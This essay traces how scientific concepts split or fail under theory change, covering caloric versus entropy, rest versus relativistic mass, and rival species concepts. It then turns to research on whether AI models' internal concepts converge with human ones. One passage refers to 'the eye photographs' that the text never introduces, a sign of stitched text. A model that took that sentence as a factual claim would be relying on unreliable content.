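The French engineer Carnot, in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), asked whether an engine could get more work out of the same heat by using air, or the vapour of alcohol or mercury, instead of steam. He believed that a steam engine carries caloric from the hot furnace to the cold condenser without using any of it up, and that the fall in temperature produces work, much as falling water turns a wheel.

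Carnot imagined an engine made of a cylinder of air with a piston, a hot body and a cold body. It repeats four steps:

1. The air touches the hot body and expands, taking in caloric while its temperature stays the same.
2. Someone removes the hot body. The air goes on expanding and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it, and it gives up caloric.
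4. Someone removes the cold body. The piston compresses the air further, until it is as hot as it was at the start.

The air pushes harder during the expansion, when it is hotter, than during the compression, so the engine does more work than it consumes. Because the air only touches bodies at its own temperature, every step can also run backwards. The reversed engine uses work to move caloric from the cold body to the hot one.

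Now suppose a better engine gets more work from the same caloric. Part of that work can drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the caloric to the hot body. Both bodies are back as they were at the start, but some work is left over. The two engines could repeat this forever, creating work from nothing, which Carnot considered contrary to "the laws of mechanics and of sound physics". He concluded that no engine can beat a reversible one, whatever substance it contains, and that the most work a given quantity of heat can do depends only on the two temperatures.

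This is correct, and it was useful to engineers. They could raise the limit with a hotter furnace or a colder condenser, but not by changing the vapour.

### The heat that does not come out

In modern physics, an ideal engine running between a furnace at 500 K (kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 300 K can turn at most 1 − 300/500, or 40%, of its heat into work. If it takes in 1,000 joules, it does 400 joules of work and sends 600 to the condenser. Under the caloric theory, all 1,000 joules must reach the condenser, because an engine only moves heat from one place to another.

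Heat divided by the temperature at which it enters or leaves does balance. The engine takes in 1,000/500 = 2 joules per kelvin and gives out 600/300 = 2 joules per kelvin. The German physicist Rudolf Clausius later named this quantity entropy. It makes Carnot's comparison with falling water exact, since 2 joules per kelvin falling through 200 kelvin gives 400 joules of work.

Carnot's own usage is evidence against reading his "caloric" as entropy. He states in a footnote that he uses "quantity of caloric" and "quantity of heat" interchangeably, and that physicists measure them with a calorimeter, which measures heat. *A simple model for Carnot heat engines* (2008) nevertheless holds that he meant entropy and reserved the French word *calorique* for it. *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Reflexions'* (2025) disagrees, because heat that flows straight from a hot body to a cold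 one is conserved while entropy is not. The figures below show the difficulty of equating caloric with entropy.

| Process | Heat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 J flows straight from a body at 500 K to one at 300 K | 1,000 J leaves and 1,000 J arrives | 2 J/K leaves and 3.3 J/K arrives |
| An ideal engine runs between the same two bodies | 1,000 J enters and 600 J leaves | 2 J/K enters and 2 J/K leaves |
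| Someone does 400 J of work rubbing a body that stays at 300 K | None enters and 400 J leaves | None enters and 1.3 J/K leaves |

Black's experiments fit the first row, where caloric behaves like heat. Carnot's engine fits the second, where caloric behaves like entropy. In the third row, neither heat nor entropy balances. So "caloric", like "phlogiston", has no single modern translation, and physicists had to split the concept into heat and entropy. They dropped the word "caloric", but kept the word "mass" when they split that concept.

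In the 1840s Joule churned water with paddle wheels and measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. The British physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found it hard to see how Joule and Carnot could both be right. The historian Smith records that Thomson and Joule exchanged ideas from 1847, that Clausius responded in 1850 to Thomson's 1849 paper on Carnot's theory, and that Thomson published his own theory in 1851. Clausius and Thomson both kept Carnot's conclusion and gave up the conservation of heat.

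They also had to replace his proof. Suppose the better engine takes 1,000 joules from the furnace, does 500 joules of work and sends 500 joules to the condenser. If 400 joules of that work are used to run the ideal engine backwards, it takes 600 joules from the condenser and returns 1,000 to the furnace. The furnace has no net loss, the condenser has lost 100 joules, and 100 joules of work are left over. The energy balances, so the two engines can't be ruled out on the grounds that they create work from nothing.

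To rule them out, physicists needed a new premise. In Thomson's version, no machine can do work merely by cooling the coldest thing around it. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) credits Clausius with repairing Carnot's proof in 1850. *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) describes how Clausius later defined entropy from Carnot's principle.

### Does success show that a concept refers to something?

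Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists twelve theories that worked well although, as far as we can judge, their central terms referred to nothing. They include the theories of phlogiston, caloric and the ether that was supposed to carry light. Laudan uses the list to argue against the view, held by many philosophers, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. Laudan adds that theories about real things can fail for a long time, as continental drift did for some thirty years.

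Caloric is one of the stronger entries on this list, which also includes the theory that living things arise spontaneously from dead matter. It is stronger because Laplace's formula and Carnot's limit are exact, general and still in use.

The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that we should credit only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. In his view, the laws of calorimetry, rapid compression and Carnot's engine never depended on heat being a material substance, and they all follow from modern thermodynamics. Chang (2002) disagrees, arguing in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes.

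Psillos is right that the formula for the speed of sound can be derived without caloric. The derivation needs two measured heat capacities and the assumption that no heat enters or leaves during a vibration, and it would be the same in a modern textbook. But as Chang points out, Laplace connected the speed of sound with the two heat capacities because he thought compression squeezed latent caloric out of the air. A rule against mentioning caloric might have prevented him from discovering the formula.

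Carnot's engine is a harder case for Psillos. Carnot's proof doesn't require heat to be a fluid, but it does rely on the false assumption that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in. Carnot wrote that nobody had ever questioned this assumption, and that to deny it "would be to overthrow the whole theory of heat". Psillos can correctly answer that the conclusion also follows without it, but that derivation needs a further premise that nobody had stated in 1824.

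Structural realists make a more modest claim, that science can tell us how hidden things like heat are related to each other and to what we observe, but not what they are in themselves. John Worrall, who revived the view in 1989, pointed to equations that survive a change of theory. Votsis and Schurz test the idea on expansion, which the old and new theories explain with the same structure. In the old theory more caloric means more repulsion and so a larger volume, while in the new one more molecular motion means more pressure and so a larger volume. Lecture slides from New York University give a similar case from the period, in which supporters of a theory of heat as vibration could derive the usual equation for heat conduction by replacing caloric with vibrational energy.

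The formula for sound fits structural realism because it survived unchanged. For the engine, the dependence on two temperatures survived, but the equation "heat in equals heat out" did not. Structural realists can save that equation by reading "heat" as "entropy", but the same reading would make the equations for mixing hot and cold water false. They therefore have to decide which quantity each equation describes, and nobody could do that before Clausius.

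Laudan had already made a similar objection to crediting only parts of a theory. If a test confirms only some of a theory's claims, a very successful theory may still contain important false claims. This seems to me the most serious problem with both replies for anyone who has to use a concept now.

Psillos and the structural realists both pick out the sound parts of the caloric theory using the theory that replaced it, which a physicist in 1824 did not have.

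Chang goes further and argues that even when later scientists keep part of a theory, this doesn't show that the part is true. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical evidence can settle the continuing dispute by showing who better describes Black's and Lavoisier's views on whether heat is a material substance.

Some of the disagreement may come from which words physicists happened to keep. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, asks what we would say if physicists had kept the word "caloric", and warns that dropping a word can hide how much of a theory survived. Callendar (1911) thought the science of heat could have developed nearly as well along caloric lines. But physicists who kept the word would have had to stop using it for one of the two quantities.

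### Where caloric stops working

The caloric theory gives right answers when heat moves without doing work, as in Black's experiments, and when no heat moves at all, as in a sound wave. *Classical Thermodynamics Revisited* (2020) states the condition mathematically. A body contains a definite amount of caloric only if there is a quantity Q that depends only on the body's present state and changes by exactly the amount of heat that flows in or out. Typically, such a Q exists only if the system has two separate parts, one that stores heat and one that is purely mechanical. A cylinder of hot gas does not meet this condition, because heating the gas changes the pressure that drives the piston.

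The concept of caloric gives no sign of this limit. A physicist who moved from studying melting ice to studying steam engines would have used the same word, units and conservation rule. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work and a mathematical theory* (2013) remarks that someone who looked only at the theory's most impressive results might conclude even today that it was right.

Some experiments counted against the caloric theory, but physicists could explain them away. In 1798 Count Rumford found that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring went on. Defenders of caloric answered that friction released only a tiny share of the caloric in the metal. *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics* (Mendoza, 1961) summarises the standard account, in which Rumford's work and a similar experiment with ice destroyed the basis of the theory, yet half a century passed before Joule measured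 the effect accurately. Votsis and Schurz point out that the rival theory, in which heat is motion, was still too undeveloped to compete.

Carnot had doubts about the caloric theory. He wrote in his book that many experimental facts seemed almost inexplicable, and in notes he never published he concluded that heat is "nothing but motive power".

Steam engines in Carnot's day turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, so they gave little evidence against the caloric theory. If an engine turns 3% into work, 970 of every 1,000 joules reach the condenser, and a small leak could explain the missing 30. The error grows as engines become more efficient. At 40%, someone who relies on the caloric theory will expect all 1,000 joules to reach the condenser, two thirds more than the 600 that do.

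Suppose an AI system knows modern thermodynamics but must report to an engineer of 1824 in terms of caloric. Its answers about mixing water, the speed of sound and the best vapour for an engine would all be right, and the engineer would have good reason to trust it. Then the engineer asks how much heat the condenser of the 40% engine will receive. The true answer is 600 joules, but this looks like a mistake to the engineer because 400 joules of caloric have disappeared. The engineer would instead accept 1,000 joules, which is wrong.

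A long run of correct answers in familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence about questions outside the range where those concepts work, and checking the reasoning against the same concepts can make matters worse. The engineer would do better to measure how much the condenser water warms up, which requires a thermometer and scales but no theory of heat.

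## What happens when a word survives but its meaning splits, as with mass and species?

Unlike "caloric", the words "mass" and "species" stayed in use after their meanings split. An old sentence about mass or species still reads as ordinary English, so a reader can easily miss that it now has two or more meanings and is false under some of them.

### A kilogram at 0.6 of the speed of light

Mass has two roles in Newton's physics. It is a property of a body that stays the same whether or not the body is moving. It is also the number you multiply by the body's velocity to get its momentum, the quantity whose total stays the same when bodies collide. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, no single quantity can have both roles.

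Rest mass, which physicists also call proper mass, does the first job. For the second they defined relativistic mass, which grows with speed:

relativistic mass = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where m is the rest mass, v the body's speed and c the speed of light. Suppose a body with a rest mass of 1 kg moves at 0.6c. Then v²/c² is 0.36, the square root of 1 − 0.36 is 0.8, and the relativistic mass is 1/0.8 = 1.25 kg. The body's momentum is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, in kilograms times the speed of light. Multiplying the rest mass by the velocity would give only 0.6.

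Newton could not have noticed the difference, because at the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, the two masses of a 1 kg body differ by about five millionths of a gram.

A physicist in 1850 would have accepted every sentence in the left-hand column below. The other columns show whether each one holds for bodies moving at 0.6c, or for bodies at rest in the sentence about the balance.

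| Newtonian sentence | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed. | True | False: it rises from 1 kg to 1.25 kg |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | False: 0.6 instead of 0.75 | True |
| The masses of colliding bodies add up to the same total before and after. | False: 2 kg before, 2.5 kg after | True: 2.5 kg both times |
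| Force is mass times acceleration. | False | True only if the force acts sideways |
| Energy of motion is half the mass times the velocity squared. | False: 0.18 instead of 0.25 | False: 0.225 instead of 0.25 |
| This object on the pan balance has a mass of 1 kg. | True | True |

In the collision, two 1 kg lumps, each moving at 0.6c, meet head-on and stick together. The combined lump is at rest, and its rest mass is 2.5 kg because it includes the energy of their motion. In the row about force, a moving lump's resistance to a push is 1.25 kg sideways and 1.25 cubed, or about 1.95 kg, along its line of motion.

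### What Newton's "mass" referred to

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass, and argued that nothing settles the question. Newton believed that momentum is mass times velocity, which fits relativistic mass, and that mass does not depend on motion, which fits rest mass. Field saw no basis for treating one belief as more important to the word's meaning than the other, and concluded that the word partially denoted each quantity and fully denoted neither.

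On this account, an old sentence is still true if it is true both when "mass" is read as rest mass throughout and when it is read as relativistic mass throughout. It is false if it is false on both readings, and otherwise it is neither. So the sentence about the pan balance is true, the one about energy of motion is false, and the first two sentences in the table are neither. But joining those two with "and" gives a sentence that is false on both readings, so Newton's mistake was to believe them together.

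Partial denotation differs from ambiguity. A physicist today can use "mass" for one quantity on one page and for the other on the next, but each use refers to a single quantity. In Field's view, each of Newton's uses partially denoted both quantities. Kitcher, who proposed translating "dephlogisticated air" use by use, wrote in 1978 that he had found no convincing case in the history of science that required Field's idea. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Field's idea as less sweeping than arguments such as Hilary Putnam's, which would make reference indeterminate in general.

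In a 1977 reply to Field, John Earman and Arthur Fine argued that Newton referred to rest mass and that "mass" is not ambiguous in modern physics. If they are right, Newton was talking about the same quantity as particle physicists today but was wrong about how it relates to momentum. This account is simpler than Field's partial denotation, and it matches how most physicists now use the word. But present usage is weak evidence about what Newton meant, because physicists could have settled on relativistic mass instead, which many of them called "mass" for decades.

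David Papineau raises a deeper objection to Field, who thought that many current scientific terms also refer only partially. If "rest mass" is one of them, as it may be, Field has no settled quantities against which to call any of Newton's sentences true. This is a serious problem for general laws, but less so for ordinary measurements. If physicists one day split rest mass into two quantities, the two will have to agree very closely for an object on a pan balance, or somebody would have noticed the difference already. "This object has a mass of 1 kg" would then be true on either reading, at least to the accuracy of the balance.

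Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, gives a general account along these lines. Rivat asks whether a theory lets us specify what a term refers to within the range where the theory is accurate, and argues that for some theories physicists can answer this before a successor appears. This would help with a problem in the caloric debate, where philosophers used the new theory to pick out the sound parts of the old one. The method works best for effective theories, which physicists already know hold only over a limited range, whereas Newton's mechanics gave no indication that it would fail at high speeds.

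### Does the old meaning come back at low speeds?

Physicists often say that relativity turns into Newton's mechanics when bodies move slowly. Kuhn accepted the arithmetic but denied that it restores Newton's concepts. *Meaning spaces* quotes him as writing that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass may be measured in the same way only at low speeds, and that "even then they must not be conceived to be the same."

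Solanki (2022), in *Are Physical Theories Incommensurable?*, defends a similar view with two arguments. The first is that physicists can't sensibly derive an old theory from a new one by letting a constant of nature go to zero or infinity, because a constant can't change. This argument is weak in the case of mass, since physicists can keep the speed of light fixed and consider slower and slower bodies. As the ratio v/c shrinks, relativistic mass approaches rest mass. The second argument, that the limit recovers Newton's equations but not the meanings of his terms, is better. For example, a parked car's rest mass and relativistic mass are equal, but only its relativistic mass changes when the car starts moving.

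The split in the meaning of "mass" doesn't matter to an engineer designing a bridge, who can keep using Newton's sentences with Newton's meanings because the error is far too small to measure. It matters when someone takes a sentence that was accurate at low speeds and applies it near the speed of light, because nothing in the wording shows that the sentence fails there.

### Why most physicists kept rest mass

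Many twentieth-century textbooks taught relativistic mass, and popular books continued to teach it for longer. Richard Feynman told students that relativity "just changes Newton's laws by introducing a correction factor to the mass". Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, argued against this usage. He wrote that in the modern language of relativity there is only one mass, which does not vary with velocity, and that people should therefore be careful with the formula E = mc². If m is rest mass, the formula gives the energy of a body at rest. The same body moving at 0.6c has 1.25 times that energy.

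Oas (2008), in *On the abuse and use of relativistic mass*, collects the reasons for giving the concept up. One is that it was supposed to preserve the familiar form of Newton's laws, but only partly does. If relativistic mass measures resistance to force, it must have different values for pushes along the motion and across it, the 1.95 kg and 1.25 kg of the example. Another is that the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²) comes from how moving observers measure time, so Oas would attach it to the velocity, not the mass.

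Relativistic mass also misleads beginners. Oas describes a popular book with drawings of a girl standing on a scale at higher and higher speeds, with the needle pointing to a larger weight each time. The drawings must be wrong, because all observers have to agree on where the needle points, however fast they see the girl moving. A reader might also wonder whether a fast-moving object has gained atoms.

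Physicists don't need the concept of relativistic mass, because it is just a body's energy divided by c², and they already had a word for energy. They needed a word for the property that stays the same however fast a particle moves, since they use it to tell one kind of particle from another. *On the concept of relativistic mass* (2007) notes that particle physicists use "mass" only in this sense.

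There is also a case for relativistic mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, starts from the usual definition of mass as a body's resistance to acceleration. A particle resists acceleration more and more as it nears the speed of light, so by that definition its mass increases. The physicist Wolfgang Rindler said that relativistic mass gave him a feeling for how large a momentum is at various speeds. Both sides agree about every measurement but disagree about which of the two roles mass played in Newton's physics should keep the name, and this depends on what people want the name for. *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* argues more generally that the reference of a scientific concept depends partly on the purposes for which scientists use it.

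Keeping rest mass meant giving up Newton's rule that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. The rest masses of the three quarks that people usually count in a proton add up to only about 1% of the proton's.

### Species before and after Darwin

"Species" once covered several ideas that seemed to belong together. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus, who introduced two-word Latin names for species in the eighteenth century, believed for most of his career that each species was created separately. On this view, members of a species looked alike, bred with one another, shared ancestors and would never turn into anything else.

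In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin replaced these fixed kinds with populations whose members vary and which change over generations. A variety can slowly become a species, and Darwin saw no sharp line between the two. This ended the belief that species never change, but it also made the other three ideas less closely connected. When one population divides into two, the new populations may look different long before they stop interbreeding, or they may stop interbreeding while still looking the same.

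The two definitions that biologists argue about most refer to different parts of this process. Under the biological species concept, which the zoologist Ernst Mayr proposed in 1942, a species is a group of populations that interbreed, or could interbreed, in nature and do not interbreed with other such groups. Under the phylogenetic species concept, a species is the smallest distinct branch on the tree of descent. *Species concepts are too important* (2005) notes that several definitions are called the phylogenetic species concept. In the version it discusses, the members of a species share inherited traits that arose only in their branch.

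Supporters of the phylogenetic concept point to populations that live apart. Birds on two distant islands never meet, so a biologist using Mayr's definition has to guess whether they would interbreed if they did. *New perspectives on the nature of species* argues that the phylogenetic concept avoids this guess because it depends only on whether the two populations are already distinct. The paper recommends that taxonomists, evolutionary biologists and conservationists all use it.

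### Salamanders in a ring and animals without sex

A ring species is a chain of populations that curves around a barrier until its two ends meet. *Ensatina* salamanders form one in the mountains around California's Central Valley. Neighbouring populations interbreed most of the way round, but the coastal and inland forms seldom do where they meet in the south. By Mayr's definition, these two end forms look like separate species because they seldom interbreed, but they also look like one species because genes can pass between them through the other populations. The definition works only if, whenever population A interbreeds with B and B with C, A also interbreeds with C.

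A taxonomist using the phylogenetic concept can remove the contradiction by calling each distinguishable form a species. But where one form blends gradually into the next, the number of species depends on which traits the taxonomist examines.

Bdelloid rotifers, which are microscopic freshwater animals, pose a different problem. Biologists have never found a male, and the females produce daughters from unfertilised eggs. Mayr's definition either makes each of these rotifers its own species or doesn't apply to them at all, although biologists have named several hundred species. The phylogenetic concept does apply, since they have ancestors and inherited traits. But almost any new mutation marks off a new branch, so someone still has to decide how much difference is enough for a new species.

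Pluralists such as Kitcher conclude that biologists should keep several species concepts and choose among them according to the question. A health officer fighting malaria in Africa, for example, faces a group of mosquitoes that look identical but mostly don't interbreed. Some bite people and others mainly bite cattle. The officer needs to know which ones interbreed, because that determines how far insecticide resistance will spread. A biologist reconstructing the history of an island's birds needs to group them by descent instead.

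Pluralism makes it hard to compare species counts. *Does biogeography need species* argues that the word already describes two distinct ideas. Ecologists use one when they study which organisms live together in a single place. The other belongs to the worldwide inventory of life, whose units are not equivalent to each other. The inventory is useful for looking things up, but scientists who compare counts of its entries may be counting different things.

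### How much the count changes

Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, searched the literature for groups of organisms that taxonomists had classified by both a phylogenetic species concept and another concept. Classifying by the phylogenetic concept produced 48% more species, each with a smaller population and range. If the same organisms make up 148 species instead of 100, the average species has about a third fewer members.

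The 48% may not hold for organisms in general, because taxonomists choose which groups to reclassify and may choose those in which they expect to find overlooked species. For a later estimate, in 2016, ornithologists randomly sampled 200 species from a list of 9,159 birds and counted the distinct forms in each. From this they estimated that there are about 18,000 bird species, with a margin of error from roughly 15,800 to 20,500. Genetic data on 437 species gave an average of 2.4 distinct units per species. The finer concept therefore about doubles the count for birds, though the ornithologists favoured that concept, and a stricter threshold for "distinct" would have produced a lower count.

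Switching species concepts changes some conclusions less than it changes the species totals. Shaun Dillon and Jon Fjeldså, of the University of Copenhagen, compared the two concepts across all the birds of sub-Saharan Africa. *Species concepts are too important* sums up their result by calling diversity "pretty well fractal", which suggests that dividing the birds more finely mostly repeats the same pattern at a smaller scale. The choice of concept may therefore matter less to a government deciding where to put a nature reserve than to one deciding how many species it has to save.

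### What a law about species protects

Conservationists call it taxonomic inflation when a list of species grows because the concept of a species has changed, not because anyone has found new organisms. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* points out that the new species inevitably have smaller ranges and populations than the old ones, so many more of them meet the criteria for the Red List, the international register of threatened species. One criterion classes a species as vulnerable if it has fewer than 1,000 mature individuals. A stable population of 1,800 mature birds, half on each of two mountain ranges, would not qualify. If taxonomists decide that the birds on each range are a separate species, both species will qualify without any fall in numbers.

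Splitting a species can also reveal a serious problem. The Red List used to treat African elephants as one species and rated it vulnerable. In 2021 it assessed the two species separately, rating forest elephants critically endangered and savanna elephants endangered. Savanna elephants had declined by at least 60% over fifty years, and forest elephants by more than 86% over thirty-one years. A single figure for all African elephants would have obscured the forest elephants' steeper decline.

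The wording of a law doesn't show whether the meaning of its terms has changed. An official who found an old instruction to remove the phlogiston from a room would have to ask what it meant. An instruction to protect endangered species still seems clear, and the official can carry it out by looking up the current list. If taxonomists have since changed what they count as a species, the official will be protecting something different from what the legislators had in mind, and may never find out.

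The United States Endangered Species Act of 1973, in its present form, defines "species" without explaining what a species is. Under it, the term includes any subspecies, and any distinct population segment of a vertebrate species "which interbreeds when mature". The reference to interbreeding recalls Mayr's concept, but the act also covers plants and invertebrates, some of which don't interbreed. The term "subspecies" is also disputed. Richardson (2019), in *Subspecies definitions and legislation*, reports that genetic studies have led some biologists to question whether subspecies are useful at all.

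The Endangered Species Act tells officials to decide which species to list using the best scientific data available. Data can show how two populations differ, but not which differences the law was meant to protect. This became a practical problem with coho salmon on the Oregon coast. In 1998 the federal fisheries agency listed wild-spawned fish as threatened and left out hatchery fish, even though it had placed some hatchery fish in the same population segment. A federal judge set the listing aside in 2001, ruling that the agency may list a species, a subspecies or a distinct population segment, but can't protect only some of the fish in a segment.

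If salmon are grouped by ancestry and the ability to interbreed, hatchery coho belong with wild coho, and a river full of hatchery fish counts as full of coho. Someone who wants a salmon run that can sustain itself without human help will want to count the two separately. Before people bred salmon in large numbers, these aims rarely required different counts, so lawmakers didn't need to choose between them.

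The act's statement of purpose lists the aesthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational and scientific value of species, but it doesn't settle which meaning of "species" to use. Ecological value may depend on there being enough animals in a particular place, whatever their ancestry. For scientific value, a small, ancient branch may matter more than a large population with many close relatives. Aesthetic value may depend on visible differences, which would exclude the mosquitoes. People attached all of these values to one word while its meanings coincided. Once the meanings diverge, somebody has to choose which one each value depends on, and an AI system told to protect species would need the people instructing it to make that choice.

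If protection depends on whether a population counts as a species, leaving the choice to taxonomists also gives those who want to save the population a reason to call it a species. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* examines whether conservation aims are already influencing taxonomy in this way. Even an honest taxonomist would be making government spending decisions without having been asked to.

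### Why mass was the easier case

Mass split into two quantities connected by an exact formula. A physicist who knows a body's rest mass and speed can calculate its relativistic mass, and can work out the error in an old sentence before relying on it. Biologists have no such formula for species. They can't calculate how many phylogenetic species a region has from the fact that it has 100 biological species, and the 48% that Agapow and colleagues found is an average over very different groups.

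Just as Newtonian mass works well for slow-moving bodies, the older concept of species mostly works for animals that live in one place and reproduce sexually. *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* notes that most organisms in that situation interbreed only with their own kind, so a naturalist who never leaves one valley can mostly use "species" as Linnaeus did. The concept is harder to apply to populations on distant islands, ring species, and rotifers that reproduce asexually. Species also has no equivalent of v/c, the ratio of a body's speed to the speed of light, to measure how far a case is from the simple one.

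People also seldom care about mass for its own sake, which makes old instructions about it easier to repair. Suppose a rule from 1850 forbids firing anything with a mass above 1.1 kg at a certain wall. The body travelling at 0.6c is allowed if "mass" means rest mass and forbidden if it means relativistic mass. We can decide the case without consulting Field, because whoever wrote the rule wanted to protect the wall, and the body would strike it with about as much energy as a five-megaton bomb. The rule should have limited energy instead of mass. A similar repair to a law that protects species would require people to agree on what they were trying to preserve.

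## Do the world models of AI systems depart from human concepts?

Physicists can write down both meanings of "mass" and calculate how much they differ, but nobody can do this for the concepts of a modern AI system, which exist only as patterns of numbers inside it. Researchers have to infer these concepts from the system's behaviour and internal activity, and they disagree about whether AI concepts will drift away from human ones as systems improve. If they do, holding the systems to human concepts will have greater drawbacks.

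### Why different minds might share concepts

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth champions, the structure of the world makes some concepts more useful than others, so many kinds of mind will end up with roughly the same ones. Temperature is a good candidate for such a concept. Nobody can track every molecule in a container of gas, but anyone who knows the temperature can predict a good deal about what the gas will do. An alien or a machine would have the same reason to use the concept as we do.

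Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables. For example, X₁ and X₂ might be the detailed states of two widely separated parts of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Alice's variable, Λ, is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

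- Mediation: for someone who already knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature meets both conditions, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either part, and the two parts have nothing else in common. By the theorem, Alice can be certain of recovering Λ from Bob's hidden variable if and only if Λ is a natural latent. Bob's variable has to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ, so it must contain Λ. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use X₁ as his hidden variable, and Alice could then recover Λ only if X₁ alone determines it.

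The theorem is weaker than the hypothesis. Natural latents don't exist for every pair of observations. When one does exist, a translation exists too, but it may be too long for anyone to find or use. Alice and Bob must also make the same predictions, whereas people often want a capable AI because it can predict things they can't. Wentworth and Lorell let the two disagree about other observations, so the theorem can apply to whatever people and an AI predict equally well. It doesn't apply to the eye photographs, because no doctor could tell a patient's sex from them.

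Whether the important human concepts are natural in this sense is an empirical question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives a probability of about 10 to 20% that they mostly aren't, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky is right to expect AI systems to think in completely alien terms. The first commenter on the post expects an AI to have recognisable concepts for predicting nature, such as electrons, but less familiar ones for choosing actions, and the least familiar where a concept depends on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is an example of the last group, because an AI that never experiences effort may not sort things by how much effort they take. The commenter puts human values in this group too. If that is right, concepts like mass should translate better than whatever people care about when they protect a species.

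### How alike are two networks?

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing networks with each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more varied data.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to do more tasks resembled each other more. They then compared vision models with language models trained only on text, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the share of pictures on the first list whose captions are on the second. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only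 about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

They suggest several reasons for convergence. Few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised case. Some networks learn to represent two observations a and b as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would produce, which is

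log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ].

If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, pictures must occur with each other in the same patterns as sentences do, and networks trained on either will learn the same similarities between events. But real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in free speech.

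*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in how networks arrange their data as a whole largely disappeared, but the networks were still similar to some extent in which items they placed close together.

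That remaining agreement may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note that in a small collection, a photograph of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because there is only one other car. In a large collection, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored at least 0.35 in the larger collections. If the list of neighbours grows with the collection, so that it always contains 1% of the items, vision and language models agree about as well as before. They seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

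Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer agree better with vision models as they improve at reasoning and general knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They tested 21 language models on more careful captions and found a correlation of 0.66 between a model's general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model, compared with 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 after they cut the careful captions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than the detail. Skill at arithmetic word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement. The agreement score rose above 0.3 with the careful captions, though two models of the same kind reach about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues again used 1,024 items and ten neighbours,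 so their result doesn't show that the models agree on finer distinctions.

Captions cause a further problem because some language models represent different descriptions of the same scene much more consistently than other models do. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that correcting for this difference changes which models appear to agree most.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, doubt that larger models will close the gap. They tested models on analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". In many language models, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". A linear map, the simplest kind of translation between two networks, can exist only if steps that match in one network also match in the other. Across 15,455 analogies,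 every language model put the right answer among its top ten more than 75% of the time, and every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. The difference is partly because countries and cities are hard to capture in a few pictures, which supports their main argument that pictures and text contain different information and a bigger network can't change this.

### Convergence on what?

Networks may agree simply because they learn from the same source. Vision models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for human eyes, and language models learn from what people chose to write. Cars and dogs appear in both because they interest us. According to this objection, the networks are converging on the world at a human scale, as people record it, rather than on reality. A network that learned only from protein structures or particle collisions might learn quite different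 concepts. Adding medical scans and satellite images would broaden the training data, but people also designed the scanners and satellites and decided where to point them.

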